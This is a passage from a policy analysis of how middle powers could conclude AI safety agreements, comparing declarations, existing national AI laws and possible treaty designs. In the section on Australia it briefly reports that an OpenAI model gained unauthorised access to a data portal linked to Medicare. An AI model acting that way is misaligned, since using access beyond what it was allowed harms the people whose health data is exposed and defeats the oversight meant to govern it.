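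In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The text is probably the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, whose signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". This aim need not conflict with mandatory testing, but some governments may find it awkward to pursue both. At least eight countries that had joined Pax Silica by June, including Australia, Germany and Singapore, signed the Call for Control in September. Neither text requires them to decide which aim takes priority.

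### "It lacks teeth"

The French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris Declaration lacks enforcement power, Stanciuc reported the day after the signing. Stanciuc also noted that the declaration sets no shared risk limits. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how effective they could be without the United States and China.

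The Paris declaration is not legally binding, so the other signatories would have no legal claim against one that ignored it. Its lack of limits on AI is a separate weakness, because a non-binding text could have included them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU pledged to develop shared thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The later Paris text does not mention thresholds.

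Supporters of non-binding texts reply that the lack of penalties makes them quick to agree and attracts members. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a British research programme on development and diplomacy, makes this case and adds that governments can adapt such texts more easily as the technology changes, and that companies and civil society can take part. The Paris Declaration supports the last point, since a treaty between states could not have included promises that OpenAI and Anthropic made for themselves. But a text that attracts members because it places no burden on them may also change nothing, and the number of signatures does not show whether it has.

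### Later governments and parliaments

A new government can abandon a non-binding text without giving notice. Britain and the United States signed the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, but after elections in both countries, they refused to sign the statement of the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Governments can also stop mentioning a text without rejecting it. The G7 countries updated the reporting framework of their Hiroshima process, a voluntary code for AI developers, in May 2026. Their leaders then left the process out of their summit texts, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

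Other arrangements have lasted. Britain and Canada first announced their partnership under prime ministers Rishi Sunak and Justin Trudeau, and it has continued under Andy Burnham and Mark Carney, despite a change of governing party in Britain. Treaties are not permanent either. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2002 and left it ten years later, but it had to give a year's notice, which gave opponents time to object. A domestic statute offers more protection than either kind of agreement, because a new government usually needs a parliamentary majority to repeal it.

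Legislatures have little say over AI declarations and institute agreements. The British and Canadian governments could join the Paris Declaration without the 21-day wait that normally precedes treaty ratification. Ministers can fairly answer that they changed no one's rights and that any new duty on companies would still come to parliament as a bill. But by then officials may have spent years agreeing standards and test methods with other countries, and members who want something different will be told that it would break with those partners. A duty to report such texts to the legislature, like the one the United States introduced in 2023, would partly address this without delaying signature.

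### Can these texts prepare the way for law?

The best argument for signing these agreements is that a testing law needs people who know how to test. Most middle powers have no regulator with experience of frontier models. If their institutes learn to run the same evaluations and compare the results, a later statute can refer to those methods and give the work to existing staff. The Wassenaar Arrangement also combines non-binding lists with national law, but most of its members had licensing acts before they joined. For AI, many governments would build the shared standards first and hope that legislators grant the powers later.

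Legislatures may never grant those powers. When campaigners press for a testing law, a minister can cite the Paris Declaration as proof that the government is acting, and companies can argue that their voluntary commitments make the law unnecessary. No study has measured whether signing these texts makes legislation more or less likely.

### Has anyone changed their conduct?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the final days, which suggests that the deadline mattered, though several other companies missed it. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models then asked developers of the most capable models for similar frameworks, so the voluntary practice became a way of complying with the AI Act. Governments at Seoul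 also promised shared thresholds, but their task was much vaguer and they produced less.

The institutes have done some of the joint work they promised. Before the network first met in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a Meta model together as a trial. Their cooperation shows that officials can carry out such agreements without new powers, but it provides little evidence about whether developers behave differently.

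It is too early to expect much from the texts of autumn 2026. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that Norway's government was working on an AI safety strategy in October, three weeks after its prime minister launched the Call, though it may have planned the strategy before then. The companies that signed in Paris promised to support outside evaluation in line with their existing practices, so any change is hard to detect. The public repository will be easier to check. Governments and companies can fill it without legislation, but the declaration gives no date for opening it.

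## Which obligations need a statute, clause by clause

A government lawyer has to compare each clause of an AI agreement with the country's existing law to find out whether it needs a new statute. Most middle powers have published a good deal about general-purpose AI (models that can do many tasks, like those behind chatbots), but very little of it binds the companies that build the models.

### What law middle powers already have

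The fullest evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen national jurisdictions and the EU as of 30 July 2026. They chose the twenty to cover every major region and to suit the languages the team could read. To check their selection, they scored each one on economic weight, defence, resources and computing, diplomacy, democracy, and involvement in international AI talks, with results from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. The group therefore covers a wide range, but its percentages don't describe middle powers in general.

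Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites. They included any instrument that defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or that had provisions on a risk specific to such models. They found 101 instruments, from statutes to national strategies. In each, they recorded the provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a complete search found nothing on a subject, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

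Of the 382 provisions identified, 85 are binding. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8, while about half of the jurisdictions have none of their own. Binding provisions often apply to someone other than the developer. All twelve binding British provisions are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

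Evaluation and incident reporting matter most for a safety agreement. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation, of which six are binding. Only two of those six apply to the company that built the model, namely Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act. The paper is inconsistent about the Korean article, since its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on a developer. The abstract is closer to the law's practical effect, because Article 30 only requires companies to make an effort to obtain certification, which a regulator could hardly enforce.

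Of the 27 incident-reporting provisions found, 19 specify no consequence for failing to report. Only three place a binding duty on developers, all of them in EU law. Korea's one reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings.

These figures reflect the text of the instruments, and practice can be stricter. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat a ministry's guidance as mandatory. The survey also leaves out statutes that don't specifically address general-purpose AI. That suited its purpose, but a lawyer looking for a power to make regulations would search those statutes first, because an act on cybersecurity or product safety might be broad enough to cover an AI model.

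### Statutes and plans at the end of 2026

The EU has the most complete law. Its AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if the developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer must test such a model adversarially (by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, protect it from cyberattack and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and seek fines. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, as 이 and 남 (2026) reported in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*. Much of the detail is in a code of practice that binds only the companies that sign it. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, removed the Commission's power to extend such a code to companies that have not signed.

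South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Under Article 32, a developer must identify, assess and reduce risks, set up a system to monitor and respond to incidents, and send the results to the science minister. According to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), the article covers a system only if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, uses state-of-the-art technology, and poses a risk of broad and serious harm to life, safety or basic rights. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall outside Article 32, though the EU would presume it risky.

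A Korean lawyer, Kang Ji-won, complained in November that the AI Basic Act leaves unclear who bears which duties and lacks procedures for deciding who is responsible when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident (김 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). On 6 November the government's National AI Strategy Committee decided that ministries should amend existing acts or the rules under them before proposing new ones, after members of the Assembly had introduced or proposed amending 477 AI-related laws in about 29 months. The committee made exceptions, including defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover (김 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

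Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires companies to cooperate with government measures but sets no penalty for refusing. Officials can investigate cases of harm and give advice. Japan's strictest testing rules are in a 2026 guideline on government purchasing, so they apply only to companies that sell to the state.

In Britain, companies choose which models to submit to the AI Security Institute, which has no statutory mandate. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as increasingly delicate as calls for regulation grow. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a model.

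*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese 2026) reports that British ministers have plans but disagree about how far to go. The AI minister gave a speech on security in October (Narayan 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*), and *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster 2026) reported that the plans included changes to legislation. Days later the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith 2026).

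On 7 December, however, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" and might cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). This worry also supports an agreement, since a developer would lose more by withholding a model from ten countries than from one. But if each government waits for the others to legislate, none can safely ratify.

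Australia has promised more. In July the government announced national standards for AI, including for the energy and water that large data centres use (Prime Minister of Australia, *AI in Australia's interests*; Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Office of AI*). It expected to introduce legislation for these standards in early 2027, according to ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

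Australia announced its plan for frontier models on 10 November, after an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health system. Developers operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation, keep security controls throughout development and use, and notify the government of incidents quickly. A new regulator could impose significant penalties (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026; The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). Developers would also have to assess risks and keep publishing their safety frameworks (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). The government has not yet settled the thresholds or the starting date.

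Canada has no general AI statute. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, argues that governments often don't need one, because they could apply human rights, consumer, labour and competition law to AI with targeted updates. These laws are better suited to harm that a system does to a worker or customer than to safety testing, since none was written to give officials access to an unreleased model. Canada also has a voluntary code, but a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that major frontier developers have not signed it.

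Singapore publishes detailed test methods, including a toolkit called AI Verify, but does not require anyone to use them. Switzerland has only one instrument in the survey, and the bill its government is preparing for the AI Convention covers transparency and discrimination but not the testing of frontier models.

### A hypothetical agreement with six clauses

Suppose a group of middle powers drafts a binding six-clause agreement that covers only the safety of frontier models. Each clause raises a different problem in domestic law.

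| Clause | Why it might need a statute |
|---|---|
| **1. Government institutes share test findings** | Officials may hold company secrets in confidence |
| **2. Developers report serious incidents** | The state compels a private company and punishes silence |
| **3. Developers allow testing before release** | The state compels access to a company's property and secrets |
| **4. An authority can order a model paused** | The state stops a lawful business, so the company needs a right of appeal |
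| **5. Foreign or international inspectors may enter premises** | Outsiders enter private property, see secrets and may need immunity |
| **6. Members pay into a common budget** | The legislature controls public spending |

Clauses 2 to 5 are subject to the rule that ministers need the legislature's authority to impose duties or punishments, which all seven systems in the next table share in some form. English judges stated it in the Case of Proclamations (1610), when they held that the king could not create a new offence by proclamation. Article 164 of the Swiss constitution requires a federal act for the basic provisions on people's rights and obligations.

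In the table, "new statute" includes an act that amends an existing one but excludes yearly budget acts. "Regulation" means a decree, order or ministerial notice under an act already in force. The table covers changes to domestic law, not whether the legislature must approve the agreement. An asterisk marks a cell inferred from a country's general law. The other cells rest on a source that describes the country's current law or practice.

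| Clause | UK | Canada | Japan | South Korea | Switzerland | Singapore | EU member state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Share findings** | No change | No change | No change* | No change* | No change* | No change | No change* |
| **2. Report incidents** | New statute | New statute* | New statute* | Regulation* | New statute* | New statute* | No change |
| **3. Testing before release** | New statute | New statute* | New statute* | New statute* | New statute* | New statute* | New statute (EU)* |
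| **4. Order a pause** | New statute | New statute* | New statute* | New statute* | New statute* | New statute* | No change* |
| **5. Foreign inspectors** | New statute* | New statute* | New statute* | New statute* | New statute* | New statute* | New statute* |
| **6. Common budget** | No change* | No change* | No change* | No change* | No change* | No change* | No change* |

Most of the table is inference. The survey establishes that developers in Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Singapore have no binding duty to report incidents or submit to evaluation, but it does not rule out that ministers could create one under an older act.

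### Sharing findings and paying for joint work

Institutes already share findings without new law. Britain's institute has an agreement with Australia's and exchanges good practice through the international network of institutes, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. Australia created its institute partly to share information, according to the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*.

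"No change" assumes that clause 1 lets an institute withhold information a company gave it in confidence. An institute that tests models by consent can share whatever the developer agreed to, but officials who share more may break a contract or a secrecy law. In Switzerland, giving a foreign authority a company's trade secret can be a crime under Article 273 of the criminal code. If the clause required members to exchange full results for every model, several of these countries would probably need a new legal basis for disclosure. The EU partly has one, since Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a suitable confidentiality arrangement.

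Clause 1 also becomes harder to fulfil once clause 3 is in force. British courts, for example, generally expect officials to use information obtained under compulsion only for the purposes of the act that let them demand it. A testing act with no provision for foreign partners could therefore leave an institute less free to share its findings than it was when testing was voluntary. Drafters can avoid this by writing a power to share into the act.

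Members can usually pay for clause 6 out of the yearly budget. Switzerland is the most doubtful case, because federal spending there needs a legal basis beyond the budget itself. An agreement approved by the Federal Assembly can supply that basis, so a separate act is probably unnecessary. In Britain, the Treasury expects a specific act for large and lasting new functions, but a modest subscription should not need one. If the members set up an organisation with its own staff, Britain and Canada could grant it immunities by order under their existing acts.

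### Reporting incidents

South Korea is the only country in the table where a regulation might be enough for clause 2. Article 32 already requires the developers it covers to monitor incidents and send the minister their results, and the minister can specify how. Schwab and colleagues mention a draft notice, for developers above the computing threshold, that might close part of the reporting gap. It would also fit the strategy committee's preference for adjusting existing rules.

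The minister can only fill in the details of duties the Assembly has created. A notice could probably require the results to describe any serious incidents. A duty to report each one within three days, with a fine for lateness, might go beyond what the act authorises. An agreement that covered models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, or dropped the condition about serious harm, would require amending the presidential decree that sets both conditions.

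The Canada Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report dangerous incidents within two days, but Parliament wrote it for goods such as toys and household appliances. It probably doesn't cover a model on a remote server, especially one that a developer sells only to other businesses. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act requires the owners of critical computer systems to report attacks. This could cover a hacked data centre that the government had designated as critical, but not a model that helped a user make a weapon while every computer worked normally.

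Japan could ask for reports through guidance, and many Japanese companies would comply. Guidance would be enough if the agreement only required governments to encourage reporting. If it required governments to ensure that developers report, Japan would breach it as soon as a company refused, because the AI Promotion Act has no penalties.

An EU member state needs no new national statute for the duty to report serious incidents, because Article 55 of the AI Act already imposes it and the AI Office enforces it. But Article 55 sets no fixed deadline, and the timetable in the code of practice applies only to signatories. An agreement with a strict deadline for every developer might therefore require an amendment to the Act.

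### Testing before release

Whether clause 3 requires a change to EU law depends on who must do the testing. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their own models but, as Schwab and colleagues point out, doesn't require a third party to do so. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, but mainly to check compliance or investigate a risk, and the Act doesn't require every developer to give officials access to a model before release. The EU would need no change if the agreement accepted developers' own tests, but the European Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act if it required a government institute to test models before release.

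Korea has the same difficulty. Its developers must assess their own systems and submit the results, and a regulation cannot extend that to a duty to give a government institute the model. The National Assembly could add that duty with a short amendment to the AI Basic Act, which would be easier than writing a new law but would still need a vote.

Britain may be the first country to leave the "new statute" column. If Parliament passes the October clause as Smith describes it, officials will have a legal power to test AI systems, and ministers may need only regulations or guidance to carry out clause 3. This would depend on the final wording, since a power to investigate cybersecurity threats might not cover testing whether a system can help with biological weapons.

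The Australian government proposes to legislate for the duties in clauses 2 and 3 together and create a regulator, which suggests that it did not consider existing powers sufficient.

### Ordering a pause

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This suggests that the EU would need no new legislation to apply such measures to models on its market. The power is much weaker for a model that a company is still training or uses only internally, so an agreement covering those stages would probably require new EU legislation.

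Under Article 40 of Korea's AI Basic Act, the minister can order a company to stop or correct a breach of the act. That power would be enough if the agreement required pauses only for breaches. The minister would need a wider power if the agreement required an authority to be able to pause a model when tests revealed an unexpected danger, even if the developer had followed every rule. The table assumes the agreement requires this wider power.

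Several governments could also use emergency powers. Article 185 of the Swiss constitution lets the government issue temporary orders against serious threats to public order or security. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows emergency regulations that lapse after 30 days, and Canada has an Emergencies Act. A government might stop a dangerous model this way once, but these powers would be a poor basis for a treaty promise because they require an existing or imminent emergency, and the agreement is supposed to let an authority act earlier.

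### Admitting foreign inspectors

A developer can invite foreign experts in without any change in the law. Clause 5 would give them a right to enter even when the developer objects, and none of the seven seems to have a law that allows this for AI. Korea comes closest, but its act lets only the science ministry's own staff enter an AI company's offices to investigate a suspected breach.

Switzerland has an additional obstacle, because Article 271 of its criminal code forbids anyone to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission. The government can grant permission, which would protect the inspectors from prosecution but would not oblige a company to admit them.

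In Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, the agreement would become part of domestic law, so a very precise inspection clause might create the right of entry directly. Experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that governments would not rely on this. The convention's inspection rules run to many pages, and monist countries still passed acts to carry them out. Legislators could adapt those acts' wording on notice, escorts, trade secrets and inspectors' immunity for clause 5.

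### Questions for a government lawyer

The example suggests an order for checking a draft agreement. Questions 2 to 8 apply to each clause separately, because one clause that needs new law can delay an agreement whose other clauses need none.

1. Is the text binding? If it is not, the rules on approving treaties do not apply, but the government still has to check whether it has the legal power to do what it says.
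2. Does the national government hold the power over this subject? A French lawyer has to ask whether only the EU can make the commitment, and a Canadian one whether the provinces would have to legislate.
3. Who has to act? If only officials do, skip to question 6. If companies must act, continue.
4. Does an act in force already place the same duty on the same companies, at the same stage of a model's development, with a penalty for refusal? If so, the clause needs no change in the law. In Japan, a promise to keep that act in force may still need the Diet's approval.
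5. If not, does an existing act let ministers impose the duty and the penalty by regulation? Check the act's purpose as well as its wording. If ministers have no such power, the clause needs a new statute.
6. Will officials send abroad anything that a company gave them in confidence or under compulsion? If so, find the legal rule that permits it, or add one.
7. Will foreign or international staff work in the country? They may need a right of entry, immunity from lawsuits, or both, and these usually come from different acts.
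8. Will the clause cost more than the current budget allows, or commit the state to pay for many years?
9. Does the legislature have to approve the agreement itself, because of its subject, its cost or the new law it requires? If so, the government may be able to submit the agreement and the bill together.
10. Will every necessary act and regulation be in force before the agreement binds the country? If not, the government should delay ratification or negotiate a later starting date for the clauses that are not ready.

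## Which agreement designs middle powers could adopt quickly

Negotiators can use those ten questions to check a finished draft, but they can also choose a design that requires action by fewer legislatures. The table compares five designs, from a declaration to a treaty with inspectors. Its estimates are based on each country's approval rules and existing law, and assume that the country's government wants to join.

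| Design | Could probably join within a year | Probably could not | What it would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Political declaration** | Any willing government, and the EU once the Council agrees | Nobody, legally | A shared public position |
| **Memoranda between safety institutes** | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the EU's AI Office | Countries without an institute | Comparable tests, as far as developers cooperate |
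| **Binding agreement within existing law** | Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the UK | The EU, if the text covers commercial models | Duties between governments that outlast an election |
| **Framework convention with later protocols** | Australia, Canada, India, Singapore, the UK, perhaps Japan and Norway | The EU, Switzerland | A forum and a procedure for agreeing stricter rules |
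| **Full treaty with licensing, compute limits and inspection** | Probably nobody, without an emergency | Nearly everyone | Enforceable limits on developers |

### Declarations and memoranda

The declarations of 2026 contain few deadlines, though a declaration can include them without becoming binding. Ministers can promise to introduce a bill by a given date, even though they cannot promise that parliament will pass it. South Korea's memorandum with the United States had a similar effect, because the date of the American tariff cut depended on when a bill reached the National Assembly. Ten middle powers could promise to introduce testing bills on the same day, but they would have no tariff cut to offer one another, so a government that missed the date would suffer little beyond some damage to its reputation.

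Memoranda work only for countries that have an institute to sign them. Countries without one need money and staff more than a statute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal for regional institutes that would serve several such countries. It also reports that an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so institutes would have to accept each other's results. A middle power with no frontier developer would then depend on other countries' tests, which it could not repeat.

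### A binding agreement within existing law

Most governments could perform four treaty duties under existing law because the duties fall on officials: keeping a testing institute open, naming an official whom the other parties can reach at any hour, sharing the institute's non-confidential findings, and warning the other parties when they learn of an AI incident that could cross borders.

Governments have made a similar agreement quickly before. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges a state to warn others of a radioactive release that may reach them, opened for signature on 26 September and entered into force on 27 October. It needed only three states to enter into force, let states bind themselves by signature alone, and allowed others to apply it provisionally.

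The nuclear convention could work without new duties on companies because governments already owned or licensed the reactors. A government usually hears of an AI incident only if the developer reports it, an employee leaks it or the damage is visible. Outside the EU, members of an AI version would therefore share much less information until they passed laws requiring developers to report incidents.

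Britain, Canada and Australia could ratify a light agreement within about eight months under their usual procedures. Japan's cabinet could conclude it alone, and so could the Swiss government if the agreement stayed technical and cost little. Kenya's parliament would have to approve it, but the vote can be quick.

The EU is the difficult case. If the agreement covers how regulators share information about models on the EU market, probably only the EU can join, not its member states. The EU took 20 months to ratify the AI Convention after signing it. Negotiators could leave the information-sharing chapter open for the EU to join later, and France and Germany could meanwhile join the chapter on joint research.

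Some governments may want to add a promise not to weaken existing law. That would turn the testing duties in the EU's AI Act into an obligation to other countries without requiring a new statute. But Japan would need the Diet's approval for a promise to keep a law in force, and the EU would have less freedom to amend the act.

Countries can also legislate before joining an agreement. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes that countries regulate frontier AI at home, through measures such as risk assessments, approval before training and reports on the use of data centres. An international agency would then harmonise and monitor the national systems. A country that already had such a law could join the agency relatively quickly, but its legislators would have had to pass the law without knowing whether other countries would follow.

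### A framework convention with later protocols

A framework convention sets out aims, institutions and a procedure, and leaves most precise duties to later protocols that states join separately. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas argue that this may be the most workable treaty for AI, but warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid with a wide scope and specific obligations on issues where states already agree. Scholefield and colleagues report that Villalobos and Maas also advise negotiators to list the planned protocols in the convention, with a timetable for each, and to offer members benefits such as market access.

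Adopting a framework convention first and a protocol later has worked quickly at least once. States adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals, in September 1987. The protocol entered into force in January 1989. On climate change, states adopted the framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol did not enter into force until 2005.

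Whether a parliament must pass a statute before ratification depends largely on what counts as an issue on which states "already agree". Many governments have declared that developers should test their models and report serious incidents, but Schwab and colleagues found binding reporting duties on developers only in EU law. If the convention included such a duty, most members would need a statute before they could ratify any of it. If negotiators moved the duty to a protocol, more countries could join the convention early.

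Splitting an agreement into a framework convention and protocols adds a vote in some countries. Norway's parliament might have to consent to the convention and again to each protocol, and Swiss voters could demand a referendum on both. Canada would need an act only for the protocol. The AI Convention is a framework convention and has had only one ratification in two years, which suggests that governments can take a long time to ratify even a flexible text when they see no urgency.

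### What the published treaty drafts ask of parliaments

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors into monitored facilities, and some AI research would become illegal.

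MIRI's proposed agreement would ban AI training above a compute threshold that is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of South Korea's threshold. Joining would therefore mean replacing even the strictest AI laws that middle powers have.

Under Article IX of the draft, each party "enacts or amends legal statutes as necessary" to punish restricted research. Other articles would need statutes too. Every party would have to stop private companies from training above the limit and admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a developer planning a monitored run would also have to hand over its code and data for review. Article X voids confidentiality agreements that would silence a whistleblower, and in Canada this would again involve the provinces.

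Some constitutions would make approval even harder. Norway's requires a three-quarters majority in the Storting before an international organisation may exercise powers that normally belong to Norwegian authorities. MIRI's proposed technical body could order a training run in Norway to pause, which might well count as such a power. In South Korea, the same power would probably count as a limit on sovereignty, so the agreement would need the National Assembly's consent.

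The draft's amendment procedure is an even greater problem for middle powers. An Executive Council, which would at first include only the United States and China, could amend the treaty by consensus, and the amendment would bind every party without national ratification. Parliaments would have to give advance approval to changes that two foreign governments might later agree on. The articles on governance, amendment and withdrawal set no rules for signature or ratification. However, Executive Council members would pay the regular budget, so other countries' legislatures would not need to approve a contribution.

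Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which development above a compute threshold could continue only under audit, and governments would have to pause a model if safety institutes found its risks unacceptable. The paper treats slow ratification as a general obstacle and has no section on how countries would change their laws. The plan depends on safety institutes, which outside the EU mostly have no power to act on their findings.

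Some of the measures that Scholefield and colleagues consider ready for use would also need legislation in many countries. They want cloud companies to check and report on their customers, and AI companies to report incidents. They would also like the treaty to cover military models, which would involve the member states in the EU's case.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* summarises a proposal, published at asi-prevention.com, for a binding pact that middle powers could start without the superpowers. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from outside the group. Countries that continued dangerous research would face escalating penalties, up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The pact would take effect once its signatories accounted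 for at least 20 per cent of both world economic output and world population.

The population test is the harder one for rich countries. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have roughly 30 per cent of world output but only about 9 per cent of the world's people. The EU and India together would just meet both tests. India's government can ratify without a parliamentary vote, but the EU would need approval from at least the Council and the European Parliament.

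The summary does not discuss parliaments or statutes, but parts of the pact could rest on existing law. Many middle powers have acts that let ministers restrict exports, and some have acts for sanctions. Limits on imported AI services would often need new legislation. EU sanctions require unanimity among member governments, so any one of them could keep the EU out of the sanctions chapter. The clause on self-defence would make the pact a political treaty in Germany, where such treaties require a federal act, and probably in Japan. The pact is also intended to support a verification system such as Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft, and members that adopted that system would need the statutes it requires.

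Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An auditor needs a legal right to enter a company and see its records, and few middle powers outside the EU could grant that right without a new statute.

### Drafting devices that save time

**Provisional application** creates legal duties before a government ratifies a treaty. In 2014, arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion under an energy treaty that Russia had signed but never ratified. They found that Russia had been bound to apply the treaty provisionally.

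Some legislatures limit provisional application, which lets a government apply a treaty before ratifying it. The Swiss government may use it only for urgent and important interests, and must within six months either ask the Federal Assembly to approve the treaty or stop applying it. Provisional application suits chapters about officials, which could start at signature while the chapters on companies wait for statutes.

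**Entry into force after few ratifications** lets countries that ratify quickly start without waiting for slower ones, as it did for the Indo-Pacific supply chain agreement. It is less attractive when the agreement burdens companies, because the first members would regulate their own developers while competitors elsewhere did not face the same rules. Negotiators could set a low threshold for the agreement as a whole and a higher one for the clauses that burden companies, based on the number of members or their share of the AI market.

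**Opt-in annexes** let states join a common core and choose further duties. Countries that join the main treaty on pollution from ships must accept its annexes on oil and on liquid chemicals in bulk, but decide separately on others, including sewage and garbage. An AI agreement could put criminal penalties and military testing in annexes, which would help the EU join the core on its own. But a country that declines an annex has no obligations under it, so the countries with the most dangerous AI development might accept only the core.

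**Tacit acceptance** makes a technical change binding on every party unless enough of them object by a deadline. Governments adopted this method for safety at sea because none of the amendments they made to the 1960 convention between 1966 and 1973 had received enough acceptances to enter into force. Under the 1974 convention, an amendment normally takes effect unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage, object.

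AI agreements need frequent updates of this kind. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous amount each year. If that continued, a capability that required 10^24 operations when negotiators set a limit at that level would require only about 4 × 10^22 three years later. The limit could be badly out of date before a slow parliament approved it.

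*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the MIRI treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that such numbers might stay out of the main text. States settled the details of nuclear inspections in the same way, through separate agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. But as with the chemical weapons schedules, a new number binds companies only once it is in national law.

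Clauses for federal states and the EU set out who joins for which subjects. A federal clause could let Canada join for federal matters first. An EU clause lets the EU become a party and sets its voting rights and whether its ratification counts towards entry into force. It cannot shorten the EU's own procedure, so the Council should authorise negotiations early.

**Mutual recognition** lets countries keep different rules and accept each other's checks. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories but never fully implemented the arrangement. In 2012 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration clear authority to rely on foreign inspections. A new agreement followed in 2017, and by July 2019 the agency recognised the inspectorates of every EU country. An AI regulator would similarly need legal permission to accept foreign tests. Recognition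 would also do little for a country that does not itself require AI testing.

A fixed term can make approval easier in countries such as Switzerland and, if it is no longer than a year, the Netherlands. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed term, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. States could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The notice period reflects how quickly a rival outside the agreement could build a large data centre. A short term also gives developers an incentive to prepare for the end of the limits.

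### Speed or strength

Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead of one comprehensive treaty. In the near term, they expect progress mainly through declarations, non-binding agreements and shared norms, which could lead to firmer rules. Their reasons are the rivalry between the major powers and the work of negotiating and ratifying a treaty. The slow ratification of the AI Convention supports their second reason.

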